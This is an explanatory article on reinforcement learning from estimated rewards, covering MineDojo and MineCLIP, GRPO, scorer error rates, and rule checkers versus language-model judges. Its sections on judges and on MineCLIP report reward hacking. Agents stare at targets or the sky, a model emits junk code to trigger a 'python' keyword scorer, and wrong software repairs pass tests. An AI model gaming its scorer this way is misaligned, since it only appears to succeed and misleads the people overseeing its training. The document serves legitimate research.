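# Rewards for tasks whose success must be estimated, and what estimation error does to reinforcement learning

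## Success that is checked and success that is estimated

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more frequent. For some tasks, a short program can test success exactly, for example by checking whether the agent's inventory in a game holds a bucket of milk. For others, such as building a good house or writing a good story, nobody has such a test, so a second trained model has to estimate how well the agent did. Some of these estimates are wrong, and the agent learns from them as well.

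*MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports checked and estimated success rates in the same table. MineDojo is a research platform built on Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things in a world of blocks. The table covers twelve tasks, and its caption reads: "Success conditions are precise in Programmatic tasks, but estimated by MineCLIP for Creative tasks." MineCLIP is a model, trained on narrated YouTube videos of the game, that scores how well a clip of play matches a written goal. The 64.5% for milking a cow is the share of attempts in which the agent obtained milk. The 97.6% for laying carpet is the share of attempts that MineCLIP scored above a cutoff, so it is an estimate of how often the agent succeeded.

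A *scorer* is the program, trained model or language model judge that supplies the reward. Many papers call it a verifier. An *exact check* is a program that tests a stated condition against the known state or answer. A *learned scorer* is a trained model whose output is used as an estimate of success or quality.

### Tasks with a success test and tasks without one

Fan and colleagues define a programmatic task by five items: a goal in English, some guidance on how to reach it, the starting conditions, a success function and an optional reward function. The success function takes the current state of the game world and returns 0 or 1. It is deterministic and reads the simulator's own record of the world, so success does not have to be estimated. They made MineDojo's 1,581 programmatic tasks by filling in templates. In one task the agent has to find material and craft a gold pickaxe, and in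 another it has to harvest wool from a sheep.

A creative task has a goal, guidance and starting conditions but no success function. The 1,560 creative tasks include "build a haunted house with zombie inside" and "race by riding a pig". Fan and colleagues wrote 216 themselves, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and had GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, generate the other 302. They didn't have to check first whether code could test for success, which helps to explain why the creative tasks are more varied than the programmatic ones. Fan and colleagues concede that the programmatic tasks tend to be narrower in scope and in wording.

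Their definition of a creative task covers tasks that have no well-defined success criterion and tasks whose criterion is hard to automate. Building a haunted house is the first kind, because people may never agree on what makes one a success. Riding a pig is the second kind, because anyone watching the screen could tell whether the player is doing it, but that check is hard to automate.

### From a reward to a change in behaviour

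*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that must learn to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. In current systems, it is a neural network that assigns a probability to every available action. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish. The thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random, and over many episodes it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold.

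In MineDojo's experiments, the policy receives the game screen and readings such as compass and position, and picks one of 89 actions at each step. When the agent is a language model, the prompt is usually the state and the entire answer counts as a single action, so each episode consists of one prompt and one answer.

A reward can measure progress as well as final success. For the cow-milking task, Fan and colleagues wrote a reward by hand that pays 200 points when the agent collects milk and 10 points for each unit of distance it moves closer to the cow than its previous best. The distance reward matters because an agent acting at random almost never milks a cow. Agents rewarded only for final success had a success rate of 0.0%, compared with 62.8% for agents given the hand-written reward. Such rewards take a lot of work to design, and MineDojo supplies them for only a small subset of its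 programmatic tasks.

Most of the work described below uses *policy-gradient* learning. The training program runs the current policy, collects episodes and their rewards, and then adjusts the network's parameters θ according to

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and the gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The *advantage* A measures how much better the action turned out than the average. The update makes the action more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train MineDojo's agents, reuses each batch of episodes for several updates. But it removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction, say 20%, away from its value when the batch was collected (Schulman, Wolski and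 colleagues, 2017, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*).

PPO needs a second network to predict the reward that serves as the average. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics, replaced it with something simpler, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy answers the same question several times, 64 times in that report, and the group supplies its own average. If the G answers earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

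Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and two answers are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Now let the scorer also accept one of the wrong answers. The mean rises to 0.375, and all three accepted answers get +1.29. The update therefore reinforces the wrong answer exactly as strongly as the right ones, and reinforces the right ones less than before.

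Neither formula refers to true success. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty scorers, observes that GRPO amplifies whatever the scorer accepts, including mistakes. It also notes that GRPO makes no update when every answer in a group earns the same reward, so a model learns nothing from a scorer that accepts every answer.

### Error rates and kinds of error

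A scorer that answers yes or no can make two kinds of error. The *false positive rate* is the share of true failures that it counts as successes, and the *false negative rate* is the share of true successes that it counts as failures. A learned scorer such as MineCLIP outputs a number, so these rates are defined only after someone chooses a cutoff for success. Raising the cutoff reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

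Suppose an agent plays 100 episodes and truly succeeds in 40. The scorer passes 36 of the 40 successes and 12 of the 60 failures.

| | Scorer passes | Scorer fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| True failure | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The false negative rate is 4/40, or 0.10, and the false positive rate is 12/60, or 0.20. The *true success rate* is 40%. The *measured success rate*, the share of attempts that the scorer passes, is 48%.

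Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two error rates in a single number, Youden's index:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

In the example, J is 1 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.70. This is the difference between the average reward for a true success, 0.90, and the average reward for a true failure, 0.20. A perfect scorer has J = 1, and a scorer that passes failures and successes at the same rate has J = 0. If J is negative, failures earn more on average than successes, so the sign of J matters a great deal for learning. A scorer can have high accuracy even when J is 0. If only 2 episodes in 100 succeed, for example, a scorer that rejects everything is right 98% of the time.

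Rad and colleagues' formula for the average observed reward gives the same measured rate. The average is one minus the false negative rate, minus J times the true failure rate: 0.90 − 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.48.

Published error rates do not always use these denominators. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested judges that mark medical and scientific answers against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. They compared each judge's verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models. For GPT-4o-mini on medical answers, they report 82.9% agreement, 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. These figures add up to 100%, so the last two are shares of all verdicts. Counted that way, the scorer in the example has 12% false positives and 4% false negatives, which looks better than 20% and 10%. To calculate J from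 such figures, one also needs to know what share of the criteria the answers truly met.

Two scorers with identical error rates can affect an agent very differently. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random from systematic error. The chance of a *random error* depends only on whether the attempt truly succeeded. The chance of a *systematic error* also depends on some feature of the task or the attempt, such as a keyword in the answer.

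Suppose the task in the example was to milk a cow. If the scorer's errors are random, every failure has a one-in-five chance of passing. The agent can't improve those odds by changing its behaviour, so the false positive rate stays at 0.20 throughout training. But if all 12 false positives were episodes that ended with a cow filling the screen, which the scorer mistook for milking, the agent could get the same reward by just walking up to a cow, which is easier than milking it. If training led the agent to end all 60 of its failures that way, the same scorer would have a false positive rate of 1.00. The measured success rate would be 96%, with the true rate still at 40%, and J would have fallen from 0.70 to −0.10.

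Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. If a scorer wrongly passed failures in snowy terrain, the error would be systematic, but an agent that could not choose its terrain could not exploit it. Systematic false negatives teach the agent to avoid the trigger. When Egashira and colleagues made a scorer reject correct sums written in a certain notation, the model stopped using the notation but kept learning arithmetic.

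*Specification error* is a gap between the written criteria and what people want, and it remains even if the scorer applies the criteria perfectly. One of MineDojo's creative goals is to "build an epic modern house with two floors and a swimming pool". Someone could reduce this to two criteria, two floors and a pool, which a scorer could mark without error. A bare box beside a pond-sized hole might pass. J, measured against the written criteria, would then be 1, because the criteria omit "epic" and "modern". Mahmoud and colleagues look for this gap by having strong judges compare answers with the rubric and then without it. In their experiment, the judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric, but preferred the model from before training when they didn't.

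Whether an error lies in the scoring or the specification depends on what the designer counts as true success. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a correct final answer reached through faulty reasoning. Accepting that answer is a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning, but not if the designer wanted only correct answers.

### The score as training signal and as measurement

A scorer can supply the reward during training, the success rate that researchers report afterwards, or both. In MineDojo's programmatic tasks, MineCLIP supplies part of the reward, but an exact check determines which episodes count as successes in the reported results. In the creative tasks, MineCLIP supplies both the reward and the reported success rate.

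Measurement error does not change the agent. In the example, the measured success rate is eight points too high, but anyone who kept the recordings could score them again with a better scorer. The size of the error depends on the agent, though. With the same two error rates, the measured rate would be 20% for an agent that never succeeds and 90% for one that always succeeds.

Error in the training signal changes the agent itself, so the measured success rate matters less than which episodes received the wrong reward. Of the 48 episodes that the scorer passed, 12 were failures, so a quarter of the rewarded episodes reinforce unwanted behaviour. This can happen even when the measured rate is correct. A scorer that passed 4 failures and rejected 4 successes would still produce the true rate of 40%, but the agent would be rewarded for the 4 failures and not for the 4 successes.

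Errors in estimating success can inflate the measured reward or damage what the model learns, and experiments have found each effect without much of the other. *Leaky* tests for computer programs accept some programs that are wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on such tests with training on repaired ones. The leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, and close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. But on problems kept out of training, Gupta and Joshi report a difference of only 0.20 points, so the error had almost no effect on learning. Egashira and colleagues found the opposite with a scorer that accepted any answer containing the word "python". Their model began writing Python-like code with an arbitrary number as its output, and its true success rate at arithmetic fell to near zero.

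A team with only the faulty scorer could not tell these two cases apart, because the reward looks good in both. Egashira and colleagues could, because they chose a task with a computable answer and tracked both the reward from the faulty scorer, which training maximises, and the reward a perfect scorer would have given. Open-ended answers have no perfect scorer, so Mahmoud and colleagues trained against one judge and used a panel of three others, from different model families, only for evaluation. They treat the panel as a stronger reference but do not call it ground truth.

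## Deciding whether success can be checked exactly

Anyone setting up this kind of training first has to decide what will supply the reward. The four main options differ in cost and in the errors they usually produce.

| | Main cost | Usual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | Writing the rules or tests; almost nothing per attempt | Rejects right answers in an unexpected form, or accepts attempts that pass the test without reaching the goal |
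| Learned scorer | Training data, then computing time for every attempt | No consistent direction |
| Rubric with a judge | Writing criteria for each prompt, then running a language model on every answer | Mostly accepts criteria that the answer does not meet |
| Human judges | A person's time for every attempt | Disagreement between judges where the goal is vague |

### Clear goals that are expensive to check

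One of MineDojo's tasks is "find a nether portal", where a nether portal is a doorway to another of the game's worlds. Fan and colleagues described the goal as well defined but classed the task as creative, because the game generates its world at random and the simulator has no record of where the portals are. A program could search the world block by block, but they judged that this would take too much computation. They treated "find an ocean" the same way.

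Whether a task is programmatic or creative therefore depends partly on how much computation its test needs, and a test that needs less can make a creative task programmatic. MineDojo's simulator has a sensor that reports the true type of each block in the agent's view. Fan and colleagues used it in their hand-written reward to measure the distance to the cow. A program could probably use the same sensor to test whether the agent is standing near a portal, without searching the rest of the world. A shortcut like this is worth looking for before relying on a model's estimate.

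How hard a task is to perform has little to do with how hard it is to check. Defeating the Ender dragon, Minecraft's final boss, may take a human player many days, but a program can confirm the win from the simulator's state.

### What exact checks get wrong

In mathematics, the usual exact check is a rule-based checker, a program that extracts the final answer, rewrites it in a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used checkers on questions from four training sets. They used GPT-4o to label whether each answer matched the reference, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000.

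The checkers' *precision*, the share of accepted answers that were right, was at least 99%. Their *recall*, the share of right answers that they accepted, averaged 86%, 92% and 93%. They therefore rejected 7% to 14% of right answers on average, which is their false negative rate. One rejected answer was 45°, where the reference was π/4. On general science questions, whose answers take more varied forms, recall was only 35% to 58%.

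A more alarming figure comes from *TinyV* (2025). Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by a rule checker were right. But this is a share of rejections, so it can be high even if the checker rarely rejects a right answer. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the checker rejects 60 of the right answers and all 100 wrong ones. Then 37.5% of the rejections are mistakes, but the false negative rate is under 7%.

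The error rate also depends on which checker a team picks and how they set it up. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a model found all ten integers that solved a problem but wrote them in two answer boxes instead of one. Two rule-based checkers rejected the answer and a third accepted it. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten correct answers. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

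Huang and colleagues found that recall was lower on answers from more capable models, which solve harder questions whose answers are more complicated. A false negative rate measured before training may therefore be too low by the end of training.

Programming tasks usually rely on unit tests, which run a program on selected inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Their errors tend to be false acceptances, because a wrong program can still give the right output on every input tested. Gupta and Joshi report that measured success rates on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, fell by as much as 28.9% when researchers gave it 80 times as many tests. They also describe an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a repair that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. But when a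 language model wrote extra tests to catch such repairs, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the correct repair.

A check can also be exact but test only a proxy for the goal. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which models had to infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether they labelled the examples correctly. After training, one model listed the labels instead of stating a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Similarly, Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the original problem.

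The reference itself may be wrong, as 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions are. Huang and colleagues could not have found such errors in their audit, because they told GPT-4o to compare each answer with the reference and not to solve the question.

### Which way judges err

A language model judge can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle, but it makes other mistakes. Gupta and Joshi conclude that judges lean towards accepting. Part of their evidence is a comparison of a rule checker and a judge on 500 mathematics answers, from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The rule checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. The judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. It accepted one response that had broken down into a long string of empty answer boxes, when the right answer was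 −50.

Gupta and Joshi report the judge's results as 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, but these are shares of all 500 answers. The error rates are higher. At least 81 answers were right, so at most 419 were wrong, and the false positive rate was at least 168/419, or 0.40. By the same reasoning, at most 332 answers were right, so the false negative rate was at least 81/332, or 0.24. The two rates cannot both be that low. J is highest if 295 of the answers were wrong, and even then it is only about 0.04, so the judge's verdicts on these answers were almost no help in telling which ones were right.

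Judge rewards also produced weaker models. Cai and colleagues trained four models with each kind of reward, and all four had a higher average score on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with the rule checker. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, started at 12.6%. It reached 15.9% with the rule checker but fell to 8.7% with the judge.

Huang and colleagues, by contrast, tried six general-purpose models as judges, and all six made more wrong rejections than wrong acceptances on each of the four training sets. One small judge rejected between 22% and 28% of right answers. The results may differ because Huang and colleagues tested answers from a strong reasoning model, whereas the answers in Cai and colleagues' test included broken text such as the empty boxes.

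Other evidence fits this explanation. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave judges responses that were only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. The average false positive rate was 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, and 14.6% for GPT-4o. A judge can be strict with sensible answers and still accept nonsense. An agent in training can learn to write nonsense if nonsense earns a reward, which is one reason Gupta and Joshi consider the structure of errors more important than their rate.

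Judges that grade with rubrics also tend to wrongly accept answers more often than they wrongly reject them. On science answers, 19.8% of a weak judge's verdicts were wrong acceptances and 4.4% were wrong rejections. Learned scorers, by contrast, can reject far too many answers. One reward model for mathematics accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

A rule checker and a judge can also work together. Huang and colleagues ran the rule checker first and sent only the answers it rejected to a small judge. This raised the trained model's average benchmark accuracy from 55.0% to 57.3% and increased training time by 25.7%. On science questions, where the rule checker missed more than half of the right answers, a combined scorer gained 3.6 points. When Cai and colleagues tried a similar arrangement, average scores fell slightly for three of their four models compared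 with using the rule checker alone. The gain appears to depend on the judge and the model being trained, so a short trial run is sensible.

### Human judges

BASALT, a Minecraft competition launched in 2021, uses human judges to evaluate agents on four open-ended tasks. They need no success function and can consider qualities that nobody has managed to write down. Fan and colleagues describe human scoring as precise but more expensive than a learned metric.

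The time people spend judging depends mostly on how many tasks there are. Fan and colleagues recommend 100 test episodes per task. At that rate, evaluating one agent on four tasks means watching 400 recordings, which takes just under seven hours at a minute each. MineDojo's 1,560 creative tasks would require 156,000 recordings and 2,600 hours for every agent tested. Fan and colleagues instead had human judges pick out 100 successful and 100 failed recordings for each of four creative tasks, then used these 800 examples to test MineCLIP as an automatic judge.

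Scoring every attempt during training would take far more time. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 questions before each round of updates, for a total of 8,192 answers. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need almost 23 hours to score one round. One of their runs lasted 700 rounds, and scoring all of them would take nearly 16,000 hours.

### Questions that settle the choice

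An exact check is the natural starting point if a program can tell from the simulator's state or from the answer whether the goal was met, and can do so within the project's budget. A program can check whether an agent has milked a cow, and it might be able to check whether the agent has found a portal. Some writing tasks can also be checked this way once someone has recast them in a suitable form. If the task is to build a house that looks "epic", the project has to choose between a learned scorer, a judge and people.

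Even an exact check may measure only a stand-in for the goal. One way to find out is to look for false positives, which are attempts that pass without achieving the goal, as the automated attacker did with software repairs. It is equally useful to look for false negatives by writing correct answers in unusual forms and seeing whether the check rejects them. A check can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

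The number of attempts that need a score also matters. People can judge a few hundred at the end of a project but not the millions in a long training run. A judge model can score that many, though it adds computation to every round.

Finally, can the project set aside a few exact or human checks for audit? At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o score the model's new answers to 1,000 training questions, about an eighth of the number scored in one round of training. This was enough to show when the training reward had stopped tracking correctness. A team training an agent to build houses could have someone watch a sample of recordings at similar intervals.

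It matters which problems are checked against correct answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, a method that can make accuracy collapse. Supplying correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they picked them at random.

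## Building a reward from a video-language model in Minecraft

Newer reward models have overtaken MineCLIP (2022), but it is still a useful example because Fan and colleagues published most of the steps from raw video to reward, along with several things that went wrong. With one version of the reward, for instance, agents learned to stare at a target instead of walking up to it.

### Training on narrated videos

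Fan and colleagues collected more than 730,000 narrated Minecraft videos, about 33 years of footage. Players tend to describe what they are doing, so the transcript can label the video without manual annotation. They searched the transcripts for the names of objects and creatures in the game and drew 640,000 passages that contained one. For each passage, they picked a random moment and cut out the 8 to 16 seconds of video around it. They did not label the clips for whether the player succeeded at a task.

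The model builds on CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. An image encoder turns each frame into a list of 512 numbers. An aggregator merges the lists for a video clip's 16 frames into one, and a text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same length. The more alike the two lists are, the better the video clip matches the sentence.

Training is *contrastive*, which means that the model learns by comparing right pairs with wrong ones. The training program takes a batch of clips with their transcripts and computes, for each clip v and its own transcript t,

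exp(v·t / λ) / Σⱼ exp(v·tⱼ / λ)

Here v·t is the similarity of the two lists, the sum runs over every transcript in the batch, and the constant λ controls how strongly a difference in similarity affects the result. The result is a probability that the clip belongs to its own transcript rather than to another in the batch. Training raises this probability, along with the corresponding probability that each transcript belongs to its own clip rather than to another.

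The model therefore learns which words go with which clips, but not how far a player has got with a task. A clip of someone walking towards a cow and one of someone holding a full bucket can both match a sentence about milking.

MineCLIP has two versions with different aggregators. The averaging version takes the mean of the 16 lists, so it would give the same score if the frames ran backwards. The attention version passes the lists through a small two-layer network that takes their order into account. It is slower, but Fan and colleagues found that it generally gave a better reward.

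### From a probability to a reward

At every step of reinforcement learning, MineCLIP receives the agent's latest 16 frames, the goal and N − 1 negative prompts. If the goal is "shear a sheep", the negative prompts might be "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow". The model outputs the probability P that the clip matches the goal rather than one of the negative prompts. The N probabilities add up to 1, so P depends on the negative prompts as well as on the clip. A clip of an empty field matches none of these four prompts, but at least one still gets a probability of 0.25 or more.

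Fan and colleagues tried two main ways to turn P into a reward. The first, DIRECT, pays for a good match at every step:

r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

A blind guess would give the goal a probability of 1/N, so a clip that matches no better than that earns nothing. The second, DELTA, pays for the change in P since the previous step:

rₜ = Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁

Suppose there are four prompts, and P is 0.7 while the agent has a portal in view. DIRECT then gives a reward of 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45 per step, so an agent that stands looking at the portal for 100 steps receives 45. An agent that ends the episode by going through the portal after 20 steps would receive only 9, unless there were also a reward for finishing.

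DELTA gives no reward for those 100 steps of staring, because P does not change. It gives a reward of 0.45 once, when the portal comes into view and P rises from 0.25 to 0.7, and more if P rises further as the agent gets closer. Over an episode, the DELTA rewards add up to the last P minus the first. The agent can't gain extra reward by looking away and back, because it loses 0.45 and then regains it.

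DELTA did badly with animals, however. These are the success rates for the attention version, in percent:

| Task | DIRECT | P without the subtraction | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk Cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 8.6 ± 1.2 | 7.6 ± 5.2 |
| Hunt Cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Shear Sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 0.8 ± 0.6 | 1.8 ± 1.5 |
| Hunt Sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

DELTA probably failed because animals wander. When a cow walks out of view, P falls and the agent loses reward, whatever it was doing. Fan and colleagues used DIRECT for animals and monsters and DELTA for the four creative tasks. They report that DELTA gave a better reward for static targets, but their table covers only the animals.

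The middle column is more surprising, since it differs from DIRECT only in leaving out the subtraction and the floor at zero. Fan and colleagues explain that the floor removes very uncertain estimates. Raw P also rewards the agent for letting time pass, because with four prompts it gives about 0.25 per step for clips that match nothing in particular. In the sheep hunt, killing any animal ends the episode, so the agent stops receiving this reward.

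Early in training, the agent moves so jerkily that its video looks nothing like the human play MineCLIP was trained on, which makes the scores much less reliable. Fan and colleagues therefore penalized abrupt changes in the policy's action probabilities.

They also used *self-imitation*, which saves the agent's best episodes and trains the policy to copy them. An episode is saved if it succeeds or if its total reward is far enough above the average of those already saved. The margin was two standard deviations for animal and monster tasks but only half of one for creative tasks. If MineCLIP overrates a creative episode, the policy may keep copying it long after it earned the reward.

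### The twelve-task experiment

Fan and colleagues divided twelve tasks into three groups and trained one agent for each group. They ran each training three times, changing only the *seed* that determines the random numbers, and tested each resulting agent for 200 episodes per task. The table gives success rates in percent, with the spread between seeds.

| Task | MineCLIP, attention | MineCLIP, averaging | Hand-written reward | Success signal only |
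|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk Cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 6.5 ± 3.5 | 62.8 ± 40.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Hunt Cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 48.3 ± 35.9 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| Shear Sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 52.3 ± 33.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Hunt Sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 41.9 ± 33.0 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| Combat Spider | 80.5 ± 13.0 | 60.1 ± 42.5 | 87.5 ± 4.6 | 47.8 ± 33.8 |
| Combat Zombie | 47.3 ± 10.6 | 72.3 ± 6.4 | 49.8 ± 26.9 | 8.8 ± 12.4 |
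| Combat Pigman | 1.6 ± 2.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 13.6 ± 9.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Combat Enderman | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Find Nether Portal | 37.4 ± 40.8 | 89.8 ± 5.7 | n/a | n/a |
| Find Ocean | 33.4 ± 45.6 | 54.3 ± 40.7 | n/a | n/a |
| Dig Hole | 91.6 ± 5.9 | 88.1 ± 13.3 | n/a | n/a |
| Lay Carpet | 97.6 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 1.0 | n/a | n/a |

The first eight tasks are programmatic. For these, the MineCLIP agents also received the exact success signal, so the last column shows roughly how much MineCLIP added. It raised the success rate for hunting cows from almost zero to 83.5%, but it added only 33 points for fighting spiders, which come to the agent and are easier to find by chance.

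A learned scorer can also hurt performance. Agents rewarded with the original CLIP, which had not been trained on Minecraft videos, scored 0.0% on all eight tasks, including the spider fight, where agents trained on the success signal alone scored 47.8%. Fan and colleagues suggest that CLIP's scores were misleading because the game's creatures look so unlike real ones.

MineCLIP did much better than the hand-written reward at hunting cows (83.5% against 48.3%) and much worse at shearing sheep (12.1% against 52.3%). Across all eight tasks, it averaged 37.2% against 44.6%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.40), but eight tasks are too few to support Fan and colleagues' conclusion that the two rewards were comparable. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 27 points in favour of the hand-written reward to 12 points in favour of MineCLIP.

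Many of the averages also come from runs with very different success rates. For example, three runs at 95%, 9% and 8% would give the portal task's figure of 37.4 ± 40.8. Fan and colleagues later trained a single agent on all twelve tasks by having it copy successful episodes from the earlier training. It found the portal in 99.1% of episodes and sheared the sheep in 73.5%, up from 12.1%. The low figures in the table are therefore partly due to how the agents were trained, not only to the limits of the reward.

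The four creative tasks differ from the eight programmatic ones in too many ways for a fair comparison. MineCLIP was used both to reward agents on the creative tasks and to judge their success, although its judgments on these four tasks agreed closely with people's. The programmatic tasks had a separate success reward, which an agent that merely stared at a cow would miss, but the creative tasks had nothing to correct such a mistake. The tasks also differ in difficulty. The carpet-laying agent starts with carpets in its inventory, whereas the shearing agent has to pick out a sheep among cows and pigs. The success rates of 97.6% for carpets and 12.1% for sheep are therefore little evidence of which goal MineCLIP scores better.

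In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) found evidence that such a score can work on its own. They trained agents in a simulated house and on an emulated Android phone with CLIP's score as the only reward, and kept the exact success signal for evaluation. The reward was 1 once P passed a cutoff, and the episode then ended, so the agent got no extra reward for staring. True success rose with the CLIP reward, though a gap remained between them, and larger CLIP models produced better agents.

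### Making the reward grow with progress

An agent hunting a cow has to find it, approach it and then chase it, because a cow runs away when hit. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (Jiang, Yue and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) found that MineCLIP gave similarly high rewards whenever the target was in view, near or far. This reward helps the agent find a cow but gives it little reason to get closer. The paper's model, CLIP4MC, uses the target's size on the screen to estimate progress, since a cow looks bigger as the agent approaches.

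Jiang and colleagues didn't need people to measure the cows. They adapted MineCLIP's image encoder to describe each small patch of a frame separately, then estimated the target's size from the patches that matched its name. Their first idea was to give less weight to training clips with small targets. This failed, because the model still learned to separate right pairs from wrong ones. Instead, they sometimes swapped a correct clip with a wrong one from the same batch, with probability

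P_swap = 0.5 × max(1 − w/τ, 0)

where w is the share of the image that the target fills and τ is a threshold. If the target fills half the threshold area, the swap happens a quarter of the time, and above the threshold it never happens. The model thus becomes less confident about distant targets, and its score rises as the agent approaches. Over 5,000 steps of a cow hunt, the correlation between the reward and the cow's size was 0.81 for CLIP4MC and 0.62 for the released MineCLIP.

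Jiang and colleagues also cleaned the training data. They transcribed the videos again with a better speech recogniser, cut clips at scene changes and removed those that didn't match their text. To separate the two changes, they trained one model on the cleaned data without the swapping. Success rates in the hunting tasks were as follows, in percent, with standard errors over four seeds:

| Target | Released MineCLIP | MineCLIP on cleaned data | CLIP4MC |
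|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 11.6 ± 11.1 | 17.3 ± 10.6 | 39.8 ± 2.5 |
| Sheep | 28.5 ± 16.7 | 33.0 ± 18.1 | 45.9 ± 7.2 |
| Pig | 1.5 ± 0.6 | 14.1 ± 10.6 | 30.6 ± 8.4 |
| Chicken | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 15.3 ± 10.6 | 26.1 ± 3.5 |

Most of the gain for cows came from the swapping. The new reward made little difference where the agent didn't have to chase anything, and all three models reached about 84% at milking. Target size is also a narrow measure of progress, because a task such as digging a hole has no target to approach.

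The chicken hunt also revealed an exploitable error in the reward. The agent trained with the released MineCLIP kept looking up at the sky, apparently because this earned a high reward, and its success rate was 0.0%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the error to training clips whose pictures didn't match their transcripts. The agent trained with the model built from cleaned data behaved more sensibly.

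A quick test that identified the best scorer before any agent trained on it would save a lot of computing. A natural candidate is *retrieval*, which measures how often the model picks the right transcript for a clip. Jiang and colleagues found that one version of their dataset gave better retrieval (12.7% against 12.4% first-choice accuracy) but worse results at hunting cows (12.1% against 17.3%). They concluded that matching video to text does not fully meet the needs of reinforcement learning. These differences are small, and the dataset with better retrieval did slightly better at shearing. A third dataset, sampled at random, gave the worst retrieval and the worst results on two of the three tasks. Retrieval may therefore be enough to identify a bad dataset, but it is too imprecise to choose between two good ones.

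### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

MineCLIP remained a standard comparison for years. *FOUNDER* (2025) used the DIRECT formula for its Minecraft baseline, and *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested MineCLIP on four MineDojo tasks. There, agents trained with MineCLIP succeeded 9% of the time at hunting cows and 20% at shearing sheep. Fan and colleagues had reported 83.5% and 12.1% with the same scorer, and Jiang and colleagues 11.6% and 73.2%. The three groups trained and tested their agents differently, so their success rates reflect the whole training set-up, not just the scorer.

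Chen and colleagues replaced the similarity score with a general vision-language model that compares two images from the game and picks the one closer to the goal. On 100 such pairs per task, MineCLIP chose correctly 39% to 56% of the time, no better than chance, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash chose correctly 76% to 82% of the time. The comparison may put MineCLIP at a slight disadvantage because it was built for sequences of 16 frames, not single images.

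Querying a large model at every training step would be slow, so Chen and colleagues used the model's choices to train two small reward models. One scores a single image, much as DIRECT does. The other compares the current image with an earlier one and gives +1 for clear progress, −1 for a clear setback and 0 otherwise. Like DELTA, it bases its reward on change, but it doesn't subtract one score from another.

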